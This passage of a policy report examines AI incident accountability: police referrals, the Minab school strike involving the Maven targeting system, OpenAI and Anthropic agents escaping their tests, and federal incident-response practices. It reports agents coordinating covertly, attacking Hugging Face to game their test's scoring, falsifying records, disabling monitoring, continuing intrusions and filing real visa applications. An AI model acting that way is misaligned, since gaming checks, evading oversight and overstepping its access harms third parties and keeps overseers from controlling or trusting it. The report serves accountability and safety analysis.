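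On balance, a narrow duty to report users to the police seems justified. It would apply when a trained reviewer has read the conversations and believes there is a serious risk of violence against others, even if an attack is not imminent. The company would send only the relevant messages, not the whole account, and would send them to a specialised police unit rather than a local station. It would also publish how many users it had referred, and an outside body would check a sample of the cases it chose not to refer. Such a check could have caught the June decision without relying on employees to tell a newspaper.

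### Canada's proposals for a duty to report

Canadian law lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. But at the end of April 2026, according to The Next Web, no Canadian law required an AI company to report a threat it had found. OpenAI could therefore withdraw its new referral criteria at any time. California's reporting law for frontier developers would not require such reports either, because it is aimed at much larger catastrophes.

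Two earlier federal bills had failed to become law. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated AI systems in general, and the Online Harms Act was written for social media, not private chatbot conversations. After the shooting, Solomon said the government was considering stronger privacy rules, protections against online harms and transparency requirements for AI. The innovation and public safety departments set up a joint task force to review how AI companies report threats. Its preliminary recommendations were due by the summer. The government also introduced a "lawful access" bill to help the police obtain data from foreign companies, but the bill did not specifically require those companies to report threatening behaviour.

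When British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, Sharma was still calling for "strong national safeguards" for AI and online platforms (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*).

A reporting law would apply only to future cases, and a settlement could end the lawsuits before anyone testifies about what happened in June 2025. British Columbia's coroners can hold public inquests, which hear witnesses and recommend changes without finding anyone legally at fault. An inquest or a public inquiry could examine the conduct of the police, the health services and OpenAI. But it would need help from a US court to question the managers who decided against a referral, unless they cooperated.

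## The Minab school strike: military use of AI and a withheld investigation

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Air strikes across the country had begun at 9.45am. A resident told Amnesty International researchers that at about 10am staff started calling parents to fetch their children (*Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026). The provincial governor says the school was hit at 10.45am.

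*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media have given totals of up to 182.

The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system, to help choose its targets. By 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the military had not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the decision comes from anonymous officials.

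### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to the naval base next door, which Iran's Revolutionary Guard runs. A fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, and by 2018 satellite images showed painted walls and a football pitch. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) nevertheless labelled the building a target and sent that information to Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Analysts often designate such sites years in advance. A former defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that a site may go without another review until commanders consider striking it.

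The military had at least two chances to catch the error. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Then, before the war, two databases displayed warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". Under pressure to supply targets quickly, staff first updated the files on missile launchers, aircraft and other urgent threats and did not update many lower-priority files, including Minab's, according to a Chinese state news agency's summary of the CNN report (袁, 2026, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*).

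The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20, and CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one, which left few people whose job was to raise objections. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that none of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Several news organisations agree that the data was out of date, though they may have spoken to some of the same officials.

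A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the school building "was the intended point of impact", according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The planners could have aimed at the building because they mistook it for a military one. But the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had recklessly failed to verify the target. The United States replied that it does not target civilians, but this does not address the finding that it was reckless.

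The ignored warnings matter because a commander who overrode one knew that the file might be wrong. International courts have disagreed on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime of this kind. The mission received no American records, so it has stronger evidence of what the missiles hit than of what any commander knew.

### Did the AI matter?

Maven, built by the American software company Palantir, combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total passed 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

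Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people for the strike. Military AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, whereas Minab was a fixed site already on a list. But officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on Maven was one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and old satellite imagery. Maven processed the Minab site with other candidates and recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes. Some users expected the software to flag outdated records, although it isn't clear why.

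These accounts fit together, with one discrepancy, if Maven passed on an old human error faster than anyone could check it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, the warnings were embedded in the Pentagon's target-development platform, yet some users thought that no warning meant the data was good. Perhaps users saw the warnings and ignored them, or perhaps the databases held warnings that Maven did not show to everyone. In the first case the failure was a commander's decision, and in the second the way someone had connected the software also contributed. Investigators should be able to tell which it was from Maven's logs.

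The evidence on the model inside Maven is even weaker. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude was embedded in the system and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This does not establish whether Claude ranked the Minab site, summarised its file or never processed it.

### What the Pentagon, Palantir and Anthropic have said

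**The Pentagon** has said little on the record. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation led by a senior officer from outside CENTCOM (FOX 5 DC, *Iran girls school bombing*). In May CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. He also conceded that it had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev). President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain and would accept the Pentagon's findings. In June he said, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

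Yet some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an official told the Associated Press much the same. Nearly all of the delay has therefore been in telling others, rather than in detecting the failure.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. The new features show that such a check was feasible, but they don't prove that the earlier version was defective. US courts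 generally refuse to treat later improvements as proof of negligence, because doing so would discourage repairs.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries rarely ask for features to protect civilians, "so they don't get them". By November, Palantir itself was promoting civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

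Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final targeting decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, The Next Web reported.

### What should follow such a strike

A *battle damage assessment* comes first and has three stages. The first two establish whether the missiles hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. If the strike may have harmed civilians, a 2023 Pentagon instruction calls for a separate assessment of whether it more likely than not did. This assessment should use military records and information from outsiders such as journalists and charities.

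In a *command investigation*, which goes further, an officer interviews those involved, collects records and submits findings and recommendations to the commander who ordered the inquiry. The commander approves them, changes them or sends them back. CENTCOM appointed the investigating officer in this case, so the command that carried out the strike also controls the report.

The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) explains. Under customary law, states must also investigate possible war crimes by their own forces and, where appropriate, prosecute them. Customary law doesn't require them to publish the results or explain them to families. Human rights law calls for more openness towards relatives, but the US government has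 long argued that the main treaty on the right to life does not bind it abroad.

Condolence payments are voluntary and are not an admission of fault. In 2019 Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on them, but only for recipients whom a local commander judged friendly to the United States. That test is hard to apply to families in an enemy country. The Pentagon also sends Congress an annual report on civilian deaths, normally in May, so the first to cover Minab would come in 2027.

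| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| First two stages of the damage assessment | Finished within a week; they indicated that the US was responsible |
| Full intelligence review | Not ordered by early July |
| Command investigation | Findings reached CENTCOM in April |
| Report to Congress on this strike | Lawmakers were still asking for it in July |
| Publication | None by 26 November |
| Acceptance of responsibility | None |
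| Condolence payments | None reported |

The reason for the missing intelligence review is in dispute. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen quotes a source who said that the review and the investigation could have run at the same time and that the Pentagon was "in damage control". A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the review, so that no agency with a part in the strike would examine it. That concern is reasonable, since the DIA had supplied the faulty data. But it does not explain why CENTCOM restricted the interviews to a handful of officers while it was still bombing Iran. Other files could have contained the same kind of error, and the people preparing the next strikes needed to know what had gone wrong.

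The official said CENTCOM had delayed the report because the failures went back years and needed further study. Cooper had said in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Officials later told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon's inspector general found that cuts had left the military unable to protect civilians adequately. The Intercept (2026) reported that the military had also stopped funding a database that could have helped it verify reports of harm.

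### Three organisations with parts of the answer

CENTCOM has the target file and the approvals. Maven's logs should record what users saw and which model the system called, although they may be on classified government computers that few Palantir staff can reach. Anthropic built the model but would not ordinarily see what users do with it on a classified network, so Amodei could have been telling the truth when he said he did not know.

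Civilian reporting laws don't fill this gap. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military purposes, and California's law for frontier developers excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Someone might have had to report a failure of Claude in the hypothetical hospitals, but when the military uses the same model, any duty to report has to come from military rules or the contract.

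The contract could require every record about a target to carry the same reference number. If the number for Minab appeared in CENTCOM's file, Maven's log and every request Maven sent to a model, an investigator could search for it and learn the same day whether Claude had processed the file. The log would also need to include the age of the newest satellite image, any warning the user saw, who dismissed it, and the software and model versions. The log would show whether the military used the model, but not whether anyone relied on its answer, which is harder to reconstruct.

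The contract should also forbid altering or deleting these records once anyone reports civilian deaths. It should give the government a deadline, perhaps 30 days, to tell each company whether its product had processed information about the target. A few Anthropic employees with security clearances could then check the model's output for errors. Anthropic could tell the public whether Claude was involved without revealing how the military finds its targets.

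A developer may struggle to get such terms by itself. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that a federal judge permanently blocked in August. A company that insists on access to records may lose the work to one that does not, so Congress should make these terms standard. The military would benefit too. Lewis pointed out that nobody can say whether AI tools are making things better or worse without assessing the effects of the operations that use them.

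### Secrecy and the families

The military has legitimate security reasons to withhold parts of the report. While the war continues, a full account could reveal how sharp American satellite images are, who supplied intelligence from inside Iran, or what makes planners remove a site from the target list, which would help Iran disguise a base as a school. Officers may also speak less freely if they expect their interviews to become public.

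None of this requires the military to withhold everything. In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version and a plan to prevent another such strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule (2026)*, an opinion article, notes that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave civilian harm. But the military has published such reports before, even during a war. After an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, CENTCOM released a redacted report of about 3,000 pages within seven months, while the war there continued.

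In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and the Pentagon published a report the following month. Data recorded by the ship's computers showed that the airliner had been climbing, while the crew had believed it was descending to attack. The report omitted that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters, which became public years later, but it still gave outsiders an account they could check.

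To protect candid testimony after a serious crash, the US Air Force can run a confidential safety investigation alongside a separate one that produces a public report. It briefs the relatives of the dead on the public investigation. The Pentagon could do the same when a strike that used AI kills civilians. For Minab, the public report could confirm that an American missile hit the school, give the age of the data, and explain who overrode the warnings and what Maven contributed. Much of this has already appeared in the press, so confirming it would reveal little, and the families would get an answer from the organisation responsible.

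They have little chance of forcing one. US law bars most claims against the government over combat, and some courts have extended that protection to contractors. The UN mission called for full reparations, but its findings are not binding. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on the 1988 airliner, without admitting liability, but only in 1996, after Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice.

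## How OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' intrusions in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next three months, Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had entered real companies' systems, filed visa applications with the US State Department and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip.

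No one died in these incidents, but they are relevant here because each developer was also the operator. Each company ran its own agents, held the logs and largely decided whom to tell, since even the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold of California's reporting law, according to state officials.

### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off. It meant each agent to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service in mid-May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both at about that time.

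On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. This time the responders found the break-in, took the service offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

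OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But its responders had identified the message board eight days before the July alert, and another team had seen one in May. That information did not reach the people making the decisions. Something similar happened at Cruise, where engineers knew about the dragging but the paralegal drafting the crash report did not.

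Stopping the June test would probably not have protected Hugging Face, because agents from later tests did the damage. OpenAI's decision to restart on 7 July mattered more. By then it had closed the routes it knew about but, by its own account, had not yet understood the wider implications of what the agents were doing.

### How two companies discovered they had the same incident

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

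On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity inside its own network. Responders found login credentials for Hugging Face among the files the agents had left on an outside service, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own breach, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not realised its test was connected to the breach until that exchange. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection that day and the public on 21 July.

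OpenAI disclosed the intrusion quickly once it knew, but it took a week to find out, and the victim noticed first. The two companies made the connection by comparing specific details, which is a good reason to include such details in early warnings.

### What OpenAI published in August

Hugging Face published its post-mortem on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found Hugging Face's post-mortem the more technical of the two, with code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI's 37-page report was nearly all prose.

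OpenAI's technical report includes facts that embarrass the company, such as the advice to let the June test continue. Readers of the shorter public version, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), could miss that advice because the 16-event timeline omits the 27 June alert. The technical report does not explain why the on-call staff thought it was safe to continue. OpenAI wrote that it was focusing on technical lessons and was still separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing.

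Forlini also noted that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents and did not answer her question about them. The wording matters because badly worded instructions would shift some of the blame from the model to the people who wrote them. The outside investigators partly filled this gap by reporting that OpenAI told the agents to use one specified weakness in the target software and warned them that any other approach would fail.

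### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also let in three outsiders, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work.

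OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the data came from the last seven of those 18 days. The period left out the first signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. The investigators agreed to leave out:

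- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned its repairs

Within those limits, the investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. It also found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automated scoring of their test worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. Many reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce those. In their written reasoning, the agents had identified the attack as out of bounds.

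The investigators depended on OpenAI for all their data, so they tested whether it was complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. This check would have made it hard for a company to hide the worst transcripts, provided the message records were complete.

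Other weaknesses were harder to fix. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The investigators also could not run the other model, which accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had stopped using it on 25 July. That was a sensible way to contain the danger, but it left outsiders unable to repeat the test under different conditions.

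OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators kept the right to describe the scope of their work and to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that they could not otherwise disclose. They wrote that it had not. This safeguard is worth copying because readers can learn that a harmful cut was made without learning what was removed.

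Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the investigators had done a good job but had hardly touched "OpenAI's organizational failures". He thought it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. He is right about the gap, but three people with six days could not have investigated those failures too. Wijk and colleagues saw value in bringing outsiders in early, while OpenAI was still investigating. METR itself had called for more. According to The Decoder, it wanted a thorough investigation to establish, among other things, which safeguards were active. An evaluator with standing access would not have to negotiate its questions with the company after the failure.

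### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and that the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It examined 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic tried to notify all three organisations on 27 July, but it had still not reached one of them when it disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

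In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests, had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a company's data, and it continued after recognising that the company was real. In another, it published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic notified the security company that owned one of these systems but did not say whether it had traced the owners of the other 14.

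Anthropic pointed out that it had found the incidents through a proactive review and that the organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, was more critical in a letter to the company's chief executive. He wrote that the first intrusion had gone undetected for about three months, that the review started two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the problem. Both accounts are accurate. The review was voluntary and fast, but Anthropic began it only in response to another company's failure.

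Casar also complained that Anthropic had withheld its logs and had not answered most of his questions. The unanswered questions included how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment, and whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July. The second was an obvious question after OpenAI's admission about May. Anthropic said it was withholding most transcripts to protect the affected organisations, whose weaknesses the transcripts describe. It promised to publish one with light redactions and to show METR all of them. The reason is sound for the transcripts, but Anthropic could disclose the date on which an employee first saw strange traffic without exposing any victim.

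The congressman also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. In a fourth incident, SecurityWeek reports, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January. The July review missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. Preparing for this outside review exposed the failure before the reviewers had found anything.

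Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. By September it was most concerned about the reckless behaviour of one model, Claude Mythos 5. Publishing the basic facts within a week was more useful than waiting, but the first post would have held up better with less interpretation.

### How long each notice took

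The visa forms came from a different kind of test, in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Hoefer reports that it submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The July review had covered only cybersecurity tests, so it could not have caught the May applications and prevented those in August.

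Disclosure took longer in one OpenAI case. In June, one of the company's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

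| Incident in 2026 | Event | Detection | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | No date given | September | By November |
| Three test intrusions (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, one not yet reached | 30 July |
| Fourth test intrusion (Anthropic) | January | August | No date given | September |
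| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | No date given | No date given | October |
| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

In the cases where all four dates are known, most of the delay came before detection. The companies told the affected party within nine days of detection and the public within eleven. A shorter reporting deadline would have saved little time in these cases, while better monitoring could have saved weeks or months.

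However, the detection dates come from the companies and depend on what counts as detection. For Hugging Face, the date is when OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, not when its staff first saw agents on the internet without permission. The Medicare case has no detection date, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI took three months to notice or noticed in June and said nothing.

### What voluntary disclosure achieved

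The most valuable result was that one disclosure led to others. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might not have searched its records, and at least two organisations would not have known that an AI model had been in their systems. Meta later disclosed intrusions by its own models. Outside testers also reported what they saw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in one of the institute's tests.

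But the companies chose which incidents to announce, which records to release and which questions outsiders could ask. Mission Local notes that the public learned from Reuters, not OpenAI, that the company's agents had apparently hijacked a German website in May. The disclosures also describe what the models did in much more detail than what managers did. Anthropic said it was following the approach of a blameless post-mortem and making repairs as if it were entirely responsible. A company can take that approach and still report who received a warning and what they decided, identifying people by role rather than by name.

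### From investigation to lawsuit in California

State officials have sought information about those decisions. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand by several states, though it wrongly described an internal prototype as a model OpenAI had "released". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

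Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. According to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about safety. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community at large. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

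The complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cites the company's admission in October that agents inside it had been able to disable their monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also accuses OpenAI of lacking transparency, which is compatible with his use of its disclosures because a company can publish a lot and still omit what matters most. But other developers may conclude that what they disclose will be used as evidence against them. Courts and prosecutors could reduce that concern by lowering penalties for companies that disclose promptly and fully.

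The lawsuit could also reveal what the August reports left out. If it survives OpenAI's early objections, California can demand internal messages and take sworn testimony from the staff who saw the agents online in May and those who let the test continue in June.

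## Reconstructing what an AI system did: the US federal practices of October 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke out of tests and into real organisations' systems. On 16 October, three US agencies published advice on handling such failures: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST writes technical standards, and the NSA is an intelligence agency that also protects government networks.

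*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers, but a hospital investigating deaths would have to add a good deal to them.

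| Stage | Federal practices | What the hospital case would add |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; trained staff | A way to rank patients without the software |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and secure the monitors | Death counts from all 40 hospitals; nurses' overrides |
| Respond | Collect, retain and analyse evidence; mitigate and shut down | Patients' charts; the danger of switching off |
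| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Evidence that the repaired version ranks patients safely |
| Report | Affected parties, government, public | Families and the other hospitals |

### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a *control incident* as any significant action by an agent that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and that either breaks the limits the operator has set on the task or weakens the operator's ability to oversee the agent. The action counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

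The Anthropic model that filed real visa applications instead of practice ones fits the definition. An agent that changed a drug pump's settings without permission would also fit, since the agencies mention unauthorised control of physical equipment. If an agent obeyed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a patient's file, the agencies would not treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident.

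The triage assistant's wrong rankings are not control incidents, because the assistant is doing its job of ranking patients and stays within its permissions. A nurse who overrides a bad score has not prevented a control incident either. A hospital could therefore follow the practices faithfully and never classify the 60 deaths as an incident.

The definition suits the escapes that prompted it. For deaths in use, operators need a second trigger that covers any death or serious injury to which the system's output may have contributed, whether or not the system exceeded its instructions. NSA (2026) acknowledges that control incidents can happen during deployment, but it applies the same definition there, which does not cover ordinary errors. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) is broader. It summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people that also considered harm from malfunctions,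 and it lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

### Detecting 60 extra deaths

Unexpected activity in a test might be strange network traffic, but in the hospital case the clearest sign is what happens to patients. Suppose the 40 hospitals count sepsis deaths within two days of arrival, a narrower group than the 300 deaths in the earlier compensation example. They expect 200 in an ordinary three weeks, but record 260 after the update.

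If the deaths are independent and the expected number is right, the count follows a *Poisson distribution*, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The square root of 200 is about 14.1, so the excess of 60 deaths is about 4.2 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a count this high in about one of every 36,000 three-week periods.

An average hospital would have 6.5 deaths during the failure instead of the expected 5. The standard deviation is about 2.2, so the excess is only 0.7 standard deviations. Even with no fault, such a hospital would record seven or more deaths in 24% of three-week periods. If each of the 40 hospitals raised an alarm at ten deaths, one or two would do so in an ordinary period and only about five during the failure.

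Adding up the hospitals' counts could also have revealed the problem before the three weeks ended. After one week, the excess would average 20 deaths over an expected 67, or 2.4 standard deviations. It would typically pass three standard deviations after ten or eleven days, when about 30 of the 60 patients would have died.

These figures are optimistic because real death counts vary more than the Poisson model allows. A flu outbreak, for example, raises deaths at many hospitals at once. If the expected number could be wrong by 10%, or 20 deaths, the standard deviation rises to √(200 + 20²), or 24.5, and the excess is only 2.4 standard deviations. Comparing the 40 hospitals with similar ones that don't use the assistant would remove much of this uncertainty. Repeated checking also produces false alarms. An analyst who watched 1,000 products this way would make about 17,000 comparisons a year,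 and should expect an excess of 4.2 standard deviations by chance about once every two years.

An alarm is therefore a reason to examine the software, not proof that it killed anyone. Changes in the scores would show up sooner than changes in deaths. If the share of sepsis patients given a low priority doubles in the days after an update, that is reason enough to examine the software without waiting for deaths. But the software company may see every score without learning which patients had sepsis, and each hospital knows only its own diagnoses. The contract for the software should name who combines the scores with the diagnoses.

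*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI to monitor AI. It also reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI monitors during tests because there is too much data for people to read. In the triage case, a monitor built on the same model as the triage system could share that model's fault and approve every wrong score.

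### Containing the failure

The agencies advise operators to decide in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, and to build ways to block or stop an agent quickly. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, recommends preparing a decision tree that covers what the operator can isolate without breaking the service and the consequences of doing nothing.

In the hospital case, leaving the assistant running leads to 60 deaths in 21 days, or nearly three a day. Suppose nurses working without software would lose one more patient a day across the 40 hospitals than they did with the old version. Switching the assistant off would then save almost two lives a day, and restoring the old version almost three. If the old version takes a day to restore and check, the hospitals should switch the assistant off first. With other numbers, an immediate shutdown could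 be more dangerous than leaving the assistant on until the old version is ready, which is seldom true when a system is only being tested.

Uncertainty about the cause also makes containment harder. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that standard incident response is inadequate for AI systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can observe. Operators who cannot tell how far a fault extends may suspend much more than they need to. For example, if the triage assistant shares a model with the hospital's pharmacy software, managers might shut down both.

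### Which evidence to keep

The federal practices cover much more than notifying the government. Hoefer lists preserving evidence, reconstructing the agent's actions, keeping tamper-resistant logs, analysing root causes, writing an after-action report and strengthening controls before a restart.

To reconstruct a decision, investigators need everything that could have affected the output, and several organisations each hold part of it. The model's name is not enough, because a developer can change the model without changing its name, and the software company can change the instructions given to it.

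| Evidence | Likely holder | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| A locked copy of the exact model version | Developer | Whether anyone can repeat the failure |
| Standing instructions and the full text sent to the model about each patient | Software company | What information the model had |
| Settings, including how much randomness the system allows | Software company or developer | How much the output varies between runs |
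| Tools the system used and the results they returned | Software company and hospital | Whether, say, a blood test result was missing |
| The score on the screen and the nurse's response | Hospital | Whether staff saw the score and followed it |
| Test results, approvals, complaints and alerts | All three | Who knew about the problem, and when |
| Charts and outcomes | Hospital | Which patients waited too long and what happened to them |

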